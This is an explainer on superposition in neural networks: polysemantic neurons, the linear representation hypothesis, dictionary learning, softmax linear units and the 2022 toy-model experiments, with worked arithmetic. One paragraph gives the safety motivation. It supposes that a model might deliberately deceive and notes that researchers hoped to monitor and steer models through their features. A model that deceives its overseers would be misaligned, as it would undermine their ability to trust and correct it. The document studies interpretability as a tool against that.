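# Superposition explainers and interpretability's turn to sparse autoencoders

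## Neurons, features and overlapping directions

Superposition lets an artificial neural network represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The network represents these properties as overlapping directions, but each property remains readable. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network does by examining the numbers inside it. Between 2022 and 2024, much of the field turned from studying individual neurons to training sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks used to look for these overlapping directions in a language model's internal activity. People concerned with AI safety cared because a full list of what a model represents might expose dangerous behavior that nobody had thought to test for.

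### What researchers hoped neurons would be

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of m numbers, called its *activation vector*. In a language model, the layer produces one vector for each *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. We can treat the vector as a point, or as an arrow, in m-dimensional space. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, which represented each token as an arrow in 512-dimensional space.

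A *neuron* is one coordinate of a layer that has an activation function, a fixed rule applied to each number separately. The usual rule in this literature is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This rule makes the coordinate axes different from every other direction in the space, which gives some reason to expect meaning to line up with them. Other parts of a network have no such rule. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to words. Applying an invertible linear transformation to all the embeddings and reversing it in the next set of weights would change every coordinate but leave the model's output the same, so there is no point in asking what any one coordinate means.

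In layers that have neurons, researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects early work on single neurons with the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the individual neuron as the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Work on image classifiers supported this hope. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation, and another that responded to dog heads seen from any angle. The evidence for the curve neurons was unusually thorough. In one of several tests, the researchers set the weights of replacement neurons by hand, based on their account of how curve detection worked, and the replacements behaved much like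 the originals.

If all neurons were like this, a list of the neurons would be a list of everything the layer represents. Elhage and colleagues wanted such a list because one can say with some confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive only if nothing has escaped inspection. They hoped to show only that features related to deceptive behavior play no part in particular computations, since even a safe model presumably needs some representation of deception to model the world. Anthropic, the AI company where both Elhage and Bricken worked, also hoped to use features to monitor and steer models from the inside.

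### Polysemantic neurons

Many neurons don't correspond to a single feature. One neuron in InceptionV1, labeled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element, so they rejected the explanation that the neuron responds to some look cats and cars share.

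A neuron is *monosemantic* if it responds to a single feature and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. Neurons in language models seem to be more polysemantic than those in image classifiers. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

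Polysemantic neurons are a problem mainly because they connect to each other. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that can't be examined separately. Olah and colleagues considered this a major obstacle to their program of working out a network's algorithms from its weights.

Calling the things that activate a neuron "unrelated" is a human judgment. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but people have no word for, so some neurons that seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things may be responding to one unfamiliar concept. This is hard to believe of a neuron that responds to cat legs and car fronts, but harder to dismiss for the more abstract neurons of a language model.

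### Features as directions

If single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, a better one may be a *direction* in activation space, which combines neurons in fixed proportions. The best-known examples come from word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction represented gender.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, such as "is written in French" or "contains a dog". This definition is tentative because nobody has a fully satisfactory account of which properties count. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind, roughly that a feature is any property for which a sufficiently large network would have a dedicated neuron. They advised against settling on that definition too early.

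The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that each feature is a direction in activation space, with its strength given by the length along that direction. When several features are present, their contributions add:

activation vector ≈ (strength of feature 1 × direction 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, which covers all features, and a weak form, which covers only some. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak form is much easier to support and, for the same reason, hard to refute. Even the word arithmetic is less dependable than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a popular set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and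 under 30% on a larger one.

Results also depend on which features researchers look for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and co-workers on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. The experimenters trained linear *probes*, simple classifiers used to detect a named property from activations. Probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which might have been taken as evidence that the model did not represent the board linearly. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

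Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They credit the rise to the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The timing fits, but research on language models was growing fast in those years anyway. The counts also cover only use of the term, which may not match how widely the hypothesis itself has spread.

### A rotation that makes every neuron polysemantic

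A neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For example, in a layer with two neurons and two features, each neuron can respond to both features.

If French text has the direction (1, 0) and dogs have the direction (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves French to (0.71, 0.71) and dogs to (−0.71, 0.71). A French text then raises the activation of both neurons, while a text about a dog lowers the first and raises the second. Anyone inspecting the neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic.

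The French and dog directions still don't overlap, however. The overlap of two directions is their *dot product*, which you calculate by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. For directions of length 1, it is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Here it is (0.71 × −0.71) + (0.71 × 0.71) = 0, the same as before the rotation. The dot product also recovers the strength of each feature. If French has strength 3 and dogs strength 2, the activation vector is about (0.71, 3.54). Its dot product with the French direction is 3, and with the dog direction 2. The rotation loses no information, and rotating the coordinate system once gives each feature its own neuron again.

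*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rotation to argue that superposition should be defined in terms of feature directions, without reference to neurons. It adopts two conditions from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026): the directions overlap, and some decoding method still recovers each feature to within a chosen error. *Superposition* in the full sense also requires more features than dimensions (n > m).

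Besides rotation, the training loss can also produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and text in which exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, is present at a time, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no room for extra directions.

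If a layer represents more than m features, each with its own direction, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and some neurons must respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons could also have other explanations, so finding them does not establish superposition. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, four years after researchers demonstrated it in *toy models*, very small networks trained on artificial data.

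### Interference and sparsity

Three features can share the two-neuron layer, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair then has an overlap of −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. The last two are *interference*, the false signal that an active feature adds to the reading of another feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Here the interference is negative, so a ReLU sets it to zero, and the final readings of 1, 0 and 0 are exact.

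Errors arise when features are active together. With the first two at strength 1, the layer outputs ½, ½, 0, which are the right features at half their strength. With all three equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as for an input with no features, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

The error from sharing a dimension depends on how often the features are active at the same time. It is small for *sparse features*, which are zero on most inputs. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest possible case, in which two features share one dimension, the first pointing up and the second down. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and has strength 1 when active. A layer that represents only the first feature and always outputs zero for the second has an average squared error of p. A layer that represents both, using ReLUs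 to separate up from down, makes an error only when both are active, so its average squared error is 2p². At p = 0.01, sharing gives an error of 0.0002 instead of 0.01, which is fifty times smaller, but at p = ½ the two errors are equal.

The ReLUs are essential here because a linear readout of the shared dimension recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that is readable by other means.

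Language has many rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. A neuron dedicated to one such person would be inactive almost all the time.

Large layers can also fit more directions with little overlap than a two-dimensional drawing suggests. By the Welch bound, among n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap of at least √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))). For three directions in two dimensions, this lower bound is ½, which the wheel spokes achieve. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, it is about 0.04, though training may produce much larger overlaps. Small overlaps add up when many features are active at once, so k, the number active on a given input, must also stay low.

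All of this arithmetic assumes that features are independent, but real features are not. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress records of which words appear together in passages of text, and found that interference between related words can be useful. The network gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped it reconstruct the other.

### Dictionary learning

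So far the directions have been known in advance, but in a trained language model researchers must find them using only a large collection of activation vectors. *Dictionary learning* is the task of finding a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each vector is a weighted sum of only a few of them.

Here is an invented example with three neurons and a dictionary of five directions:

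- A = (1, 0, 0)
- B = (0, 1, 0)
- C = (0, 0, 1)
- D = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- E = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the layer produces the vector (3, 4, 2). We can write it neuron by neuron as 3A + 4B + 2C, or as 5D + 2C, which is the only combination of two dictionary directions that gives this vector. If D stands for French and C for legal language, the second version is the informative one. It tells us that the text is French legal text, and that the first two neurons were active only because the French direction has components along both.

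When there are more directions than dimensions, a vector can usually be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways, and requiring the sum to use few directions singles one out. The example made this easy by supplying the dictionary of directions, but in practice both the directions and the weights are unknown. Even when the directions are given, finding the sparsest sum exactly is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods such as sparse autoencoders approximate it.

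Older tools such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, cannot find more directions than the data have dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues say researchers took up dictionary learning because of this limitation and the superposition hypothesis. By January 2025, they called it the most popular family of methods for splitting a network into parts without specifying the parts beforehand. Its popularity is weak evidence for the superposition hypothesis because, as Barez and colleagues observe, dictionary learning can find interpretable features even in a network without superposition.

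## Illustrated essays and early dictionary learning before September 2022

By mid-2022, interpretability researchers had a name for superposition and a vivid example of it from an image classifier. Researchers in neuroscience and language processing had a method for finding overlapping directions, and one group had applied it to a language model, but few people had connected the method to superposition.

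### Explanation as research work

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compared learning a field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller, and thought the climb could be far easier. Researchers publish ideas before anyone has found good notation, pictures or abstractions for them, which makes the ideas harder for every later reader to understand. Olah and Carter called this accumulated difficulty research debt, and the work of reducing it distillation.

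Olah and Carter based their case partly on arithmetic. If N researchers all follow each other's work, each spends an effort a on explaining their own ideas and an effort b on understanding each colleague's, or roughly a + bN in total. The larger the group, the more it gains from explanations that raise a and lower b. Olah and Carter also held that explaining an idea well often transforms it, and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They blamed the shortage of good explanations on the lack of a career path for people who write them, since nobody counted this work as a real contribution.

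Olah and others launched the online journal Distill that same week to have explanatory work count as research. In the launch announcement, Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, described articles that would combine explanation, code, data and interactive graphics to let readers work directly with a model. Distill also offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding explanations. Alignment researchers adopted the vocabulary early. On the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, Raemon (2020), in *Distillation & Pedagogy*, defined distillation with a long quotation from *Research Debt*.

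### Cars among the dog detectors

*Zoom In*, a March 2020 essay in Distill, described the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, but its other car example mattered more for superposition. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector, which responded to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer had no clean car neuron, because the network had spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs.

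This is better evidence than a polysemantic neuron alone, because the network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing can't have come from an inability to distinguish cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues called the phenomenon superposition and proposed that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still determine which one is present as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. But they inferred the saving from one circuit and did not test whether a network short of neurons would mix features more often.

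The essay by Olah and colleagues presents three "speculative claims": that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into understandable circuits, and that similar features form in different networks. They call their evidence for the third claim anecdotal. For comparison, they quote three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

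The essay relies on a few carefully chosen neurons, each shown with images that activate it and often with its input weights. Such examples can show that understandable neurons exist, but not how common they are. Olah and colleagues defended qualitative work by pointing to Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that made the microscope a scientific instrument. They also argued that claims about small circuits are easy to falsify, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

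A commenter on *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum summary of later work by the same group, recalled that interpretability methods had often produced "pretty pictures" that convinced their inventors but later turned out to work less well than they thought. The commenter's example was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision. The usual publication checks were also looser for *Zoom In*. It belonged to a series of invited articles, which Distill could publish without peer review if it clearly marked them. Distill's community was also so small that, according to a 2018 editorial, its editors often brought in independent editors to handle conflicts of interest.

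A post on the Alignment Forum recommended the essay for making concrete, testable claims "upon which you might actually be able to build a field".

In July 2021 the editors of Distill announced a break, which became permanent in practice, citing burnout and doubts about whether a journal was better than self-publishing. Olah had by then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where his team began publishing on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which cites the Distill series as its foundation. The first paper there, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), came with explanatory videos. It worked out the algorithms of very small language models that had no neuron layers. The team made little progress on models with neuron layers because so many of the neurons were polysemantic.

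### Dictionary learning from photographs to transformers

The method that later became central to the field is much older than these essays. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to small edges at particular positions and angles. They treated each patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned patterns and searched for patterns that minimized

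cost = squared error of the rebuilt patch + λ × sum of S(strength) over all patterns

The function S penalizes activity, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. With the dictionary A to E, both 3A + 4B + 2C and 5D + 2C again rebuild the vector (3, 4, 2) exactly. If S is the absolute value, their penalties are 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 and 5 + 2 = 7, which favors the sparser sum. But the absolute value doesn't always favor the sparsest sum. 1.125A + 3.125D + 2.5E also rebuilds the vector, and its penalty is only 6.75 even though it uses three directions. With S(x) = log(1 + x²), which Olshausen and Field also tried, 5D + 2C has the lowest penalty, about 4.9, compared with 5.2 for the sum that includes E and 6.7 for 3A + 4B + 2C.

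Olshausen and Field first tested the procedure on artificial images built from components they had chosen, and it recovered those components even when they overlapped. Then they trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the patterns became small, oriented edges like those the brain cells respond to. Principal component analysis gave patterns that covered the whole patch, most of which resembled nothing in the visual cortex. There were fewer patterns than the 256 pixels in a patch, but the procedure allowed for more, and they studied the case with more patterns than dimensions in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

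Twenty years later, computer scientists at Princeton applied the same idea to words with several meanings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016; journal version 2018), Arora, Li and colleagues argued that the embedding of "tie" is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses, such as the garment and the drawn match, would have had as separate words. They used the phrase "linear superposition". They derived from a simple model of how text is produced that each sense's weight should equal its share of the word's uses.

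To test this, they created ambiguous words by merging pairs of unrelated words into single invented words throughout a corpus. They then trained new embeddings and compared these with the predicted sums. With 10 merged pairs, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

Arora and colleagues looked for senses without knowing them in advance by finding about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space and allowing each word at most five of them. "Tie" came out as a combination of directions near "trousers" and "blouse", "season" and "teams", "scoreline" and "goalless", and "wires" and "cables", plus a mistaken fifth near "operatic" and "soprano". They noted that the last one or two directions were often mistakes. In a further test, the algorithm picked four senses for an ambiguous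 word from 20 candidates, most of which belonged to other words. It found 75% of the true senses, and 65% of its picks were correct, similar to the performance of graduate students who were not native English speakers.

These embeddings had one fixed vector per word. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) moved to the activations of BERT, a language model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. They found the individual coordinates meaningless and learned a single dictionary for all the layers. Training took about two days on one consumer graphics card.

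One learned direction shows how BERT separates the senses of "left". At the input, the direction responded to the word in every sense. By layer 4 it responded almost only to the verb, as in "the mob eventually left". Yun and colleagues checked this on a corpus with human labels for parts of speech. A simple classifier using only this direction's strength scored 96.5 on a combined measure of precision and recall, slightly higher than a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech, which scored 96.3.

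Few people would have thought to look for some of the other directions. One responded to conversions between units, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". That pattern accounted for none of its 200 strongest activations in layer 6, and for 95.5% of them in layer 10. Another responded to runs of adjectives. Its activation was 9.5 on a phrase from a music review, 9.2 when the researchers substituted other positive adjectives, 6.2 with neutral ones, and zero on an unrelated sentence. These tests cover a handful of directions that the researchers selected, and they only measure activations. To find out whether BERT uses these directions, the researchers would have had to change the activations along them and observe the effect on the output.

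### Known, but hardly used

There is little sign that alignment researchers built on this work before September 2022, although some of them knew the people and the papers. Olah and colleagues presented the ideas in *Zoom In* at the Redwood Center, the Berkeley neuroscience institute where Olshausen worked, and thanked him for comments. But when they discussed how to split up polysemantic neurons, they pointed to research on disentangled representations, which trains networks to keep factors of variation separate. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (June 2022) credited the Princeton group with closely related ideas about superposition, but tried to prevent superposition instead of decoding it.

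Neither the invention of dictionary learning nor its first demonstration on a transformer caused the turn to sparse autoencoders by itself, even though the demonstration took little compute and gave readable results. This makes it more plausible that the later explanations mattered, but it doesn't settle the question. Yun and colleagues had also built an interactive website where anyone could browse the directions, so attractive pictures of features were evidently not enough either.

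Their paper also presented dictionary learning as a visualization tool to supplement probes, and didn't suggest that it might remove an obstacle to making AI safe. It assumed by analogy with word embeddings that activations were sparse sums of directions, but didn't explain why a network would represent more directions than it has dimensions. Yun and colleagues also had to solve a small optimization problem for every vector, typically taking up to 300 steps, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds the active latents in a single pass. Any of these limitations could have held the method back, and the historical record isn't enough to tell which did.

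### Training cleaner neurons

Elhage and colleagues tried to prevent superposition first because their intuition was that avoiding it during training would be easier than dealing with it afterward. They also thought that superposition, if it was real, made it pointless to look for an interpretable set of coordinates in an ordinary model.

Their design replaced the usual activation function with the *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU. SoLU exponentiates every value in a layer, computes each neuron's share of the total, and multiplies the neuron's original value by that share, so large values suppress small ones. In a layer of eight neurons, the vector (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which uses one neuron, keeps 89% of its length, while (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has the same length but is spread over four neurons, keeps only 22%. SoLU therefore encourages a network to give a feature its own neuron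 when a strong effect from that feature is useful.

SoLU alone made neurons look much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The team then added LayerNorm, a standard operation that shifts and rescales each vector to a fixed size, and performance returned to normal in models of up to about 50 billion parameters.

To measure the benefit, members of the team judged 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart, at five model sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found about 35% of neurons interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. The difference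 was smaller in the largest models, with 64 layers, where the rates were 33% and 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU was not responsible for the whole gain.

LayerNorm also undid part of what SoLU had done. In the example above, it brings the shrunken vector back to the same size as the other one, so a feature spread over several neurons can pass through SoLU as a faint signal and recover its strength afterward. One of the researchers looked for such features in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" as descriptions of body parts. Among roughly a thousand examples, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to body parts after LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal, and the researcher knew which group each example came from. But if the result is right, anyone reading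 only the SoLU activations would miss these features and could wrongly believe they had seen every feature.

The team later lost confidence in the measurement, writing in a note added after publication that a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to whether it is monosemantic overall, especially when a model is designed to make those activations clean. Neurons in ordinary models may also have been more useful than the low rates suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do.

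Elhage and colleagues admitted that researchers had until then favored the superposition hypothesis mainly because it seemed more intuitive than the alternatives. In their experiments, performance dropped when they suppressed spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm let those features back in. They called this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for the hypothesis. However, they had originally added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, which could explain some of the recovery. Nobody could check directly, because nobody knew these models' true features.

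## The toy models of September 2022

Three months after the SoLU paper, Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown features by creating their own. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes networks small enough to draw, trained on artificial data in which every feature is a number the researchers generated. They could therefore check which features a trained network kept, which it dropped and which shared a dimension.

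### The network and its data

Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S = 1 − p, and otherwise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the main experiments the features are independent and equally rare. The researchers also assign each feature an importance I, which sets how much an error on that feature counts.

The network compresses the list x into m numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

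h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, so h is the weighted sum of directions that the linear representation hypothesis describes. To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of h with each direction, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error weighted by importance:

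L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The model uses the same weights to compress the features and to recover them. The blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains that if the feature directions had length 1 and were at right angles, their dot products with h would recover every feature exactly, so Wᵀ should also work well for directions that are nearly at right angles. The bias can supply the average value of a feature that the network drops. For the other features, a negative bias can push small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

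Reusing the weights also makes the result easy to draw as an n × n grid, WᵀW. The diagonal shows the squared length of each feature's direction, which is about 1 for a feature the network represents and 0 for one it drops. The other cells show how much the directions overlap. If a row's only colored cell is on the diagonal, that feature has a dimension to itself, and if the row is blank, the network has dropped the feature.

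### More features as the data get sparser

The paper opens with a network that has two dimensions to represent five features of different importance. When all the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was active 20% of the time, it kept four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

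A larger run had n = 20 and m = 5, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. On dense data, the network again kept only the top five. As the data became sparser, it began to pack in extra features, starting with less important ones in opposite pairs. At the highest sparsity, every feature shared its dimensions with others. With n = 80 and m = 20, and importance falling by a factor of 0.9, the pictures looked like the same sequence rescaled. A network trained without the final ReLU kept the top m features however sparse the data were, much as principal component analysis would.

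To explain the difference, Elhage and colleagues grouped inputs by the number of active features. With five features at p = 0.1, about 59% of inputs have none active, 33% have one and only 8% have more, so the network's errors on inputs with a single active feature matter a great deal. If that feature is i, with strength 1, and the biases are zero, the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ)², summed over all j other than i

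The left-hand term shrinks as the network represents the feature more fully. The right-hand term measures interference. Without the ReLU, any overlap increases this term, and representing more than m features never lowers the total loss. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active.

This is why opposite pairs come first. In a pentagon, by contrast, each direction has an overlap of about −0.81 with two of the others but +0.31 with its two neighbors. The trained networks had slightly negative biases to offset these positive overlaps, and longer arrows to make up for the strength that the biases removed.

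### Two features in one dimension

You can check the two-feature case of Shi and colleagues by hand. With one on/off feature pointing up and the other down, the layer's single number is h = x₁ − x₂. At p = 0.05, the four possible inputs are:

| Features (x₁, x₂) | Probability | h | ReLU reading | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.9025 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.0475 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
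| (0, 1) | 0.0475 | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.0025 | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The average squared error is 0.0025 × 2 = 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 that dropping one feature would cost.

Shi and colleagues also express this as R², the share of a feature's variance that a reader reproduces. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the reader does no better than always outputting the average. Each feature has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the ReLU reader's average squared error on it is 0.0025, so R² = 1 − 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.95.

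A linear reader recovers only half the variance because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature, whatever the value of p. With the same numbers, its best formula for the first feature is 0.05 + h/2. This gives 0.55 instead of 1 when only that feature is active, and −0.45 instead of 0 when only the other is active. The average squared error is 0.02375, so R² is 0.5.

### The phase diagram

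A model with two features and one dimension has three obvious solutions: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues mapped which one training produced. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They colored the map by whether the second feature was missing, shared the dimension with the first, or had it to itself. They called the map a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

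A short calculation gives the rough shape of the map. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, sharing adds a loss of p²/6 for each feature, while dropping a feature and letting the bias supply its average adds p/3 − p²/4, with each loss multiplied by the feature's importance. At p = 0.5, sharing gives a lower total loss than dropping either feature only if the second feature is between about 0.67 and 1.5 times as important as the first. The range widens to between 0.24 and 4.2 at p = 0.3, and to between 0.03 and 37 at p = 0.05. Above p = 4/7, sharing never gives the lowest loss.

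The best solution changes abruptly wherever two of these costs cross. The arrow for the second feature jumps from length 0 to length 1 instead of growing gradually. Elhage and colleagues found these jumps both in trained networks and in their own calculations, and again with three features in two dimensions. This gave them some hope for interpretability, because if superposition has a sharp boundary, a network may have none under some conditions, although it might perform worse there.

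### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To see how tightly networks could pack features, the researchers made all features equally important and trained networks with n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions. They divided m by the number of features represented and plotted the result against sparsity. They expected a smooth curve, but it had a long flat stretch at half a dimension per feature, where the features were in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

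They then defined the *dimensionality* of a single feature, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is the direction wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. If all the directions have length 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is the sum of the squared overlaps. In an opposite pair, a feature has an overlap of 1 with itself and −1 with its partner, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the overlaps are 1, −½ and −½, so D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. In a pentagon, they are 1, 0.31 twice and −0.81 twice. Their squares add up to 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

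When Elhage and colleagues plotted D for every feature, the points clustered at a few such fractions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The 30-dimensional space had split into small subspaces at right angles to one another, each containing one of these shapes, so features in different shapes did not interfere. Several of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere spread out as they repel each other. They match because, under simplifying assumptions, the loss for one active feature becomes a kind of repulsion between points on a sphere.

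The triangle reconstructs a single active feature exactly, halves the readings when two are active, and outputs zero when all three are equally active, just as it does when none are. With on/off features, the squared errors for one, two and three active features are 0, ½ and 3. When all three are active, a layer that kept two features and dropped the third would have an error of only 1. The triangle's error also grows without limit if the three features become stronger together. But at p = 0.05, all three are active on only one input in 8,000. The triangle's average squared error is then about 0.0039, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature and 0.005 for putting two features in an opposite pair and giving the third its own dimension. The pair has a lower average error than the triangle when p is above 1/3.

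Less regular data distorted the shapes. In a pentagon of equally important features with p = 0.05, the researchers made one feature rarer, and its neighbors moved toward it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs that left out the rare feature.

### Why the pictures convinced people

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had inferred superposition from a car feature spread across neurons that mainly detect dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* made it visible, using networks with only two hidden dimensions, which can be plotted in full on a page. When the features are dense, the plot shows two arrows, one for each feature the network represents. When they are sparse enough, it shows five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The pentagon emerged from training rather than by design, which made it look like a discovery.

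The results were also easy to check. Researchers at Redwood Research (a nonprofit working on AI safety), DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their own code and reproduced many of the plots from an early draft. Elhage and colleagues published these researchers' comments with the paper. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI called the work "very simple and elegant" and said it had been surprisingly easy to replicate. A public notebook let readers reproduce several of the figures.

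Superposition also offered a possible explanation for a problem outside interpretability. Networks are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. In the toy models, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. An attacker could exploit the interference by slightly activating many features that overlapped with an important one. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability in real networks this explains, because there were other good theories.

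Some of the neatness came from selection. Two-dimensional networks were hard to train, so the researchers trained each one several times and kept the version with the lowest loss. For one set of pictures with neurons, they trained 1,000 networks at each sparsity level and drew the best. This is a reasonable way to find the optimal arrangement, but it doesn't show what an ordinary training run produces, and people who study language models usually have only one run to look at. In a later comment, Tom Henighan and Olah added that the shapes were often cleaner when more features had to fit in the same space and when training lasted longer.

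### What the researchers built in

The experiments established that a trained network can use superposition. They could not establish that language models do, because the setup assumed several things that are uncertain in a language model:

- The features were known. The researchers wrote the list, so the number of features had a definite answer.
- The features were independent in the main runs. In side experiments, features that always appeared together tended to take directions at right angles or, if space was short, next to each other, while features that never appeared together took opposite directions. Two correlated features could even merge into one.
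- The features were as sparse as the researchers chose to make them.
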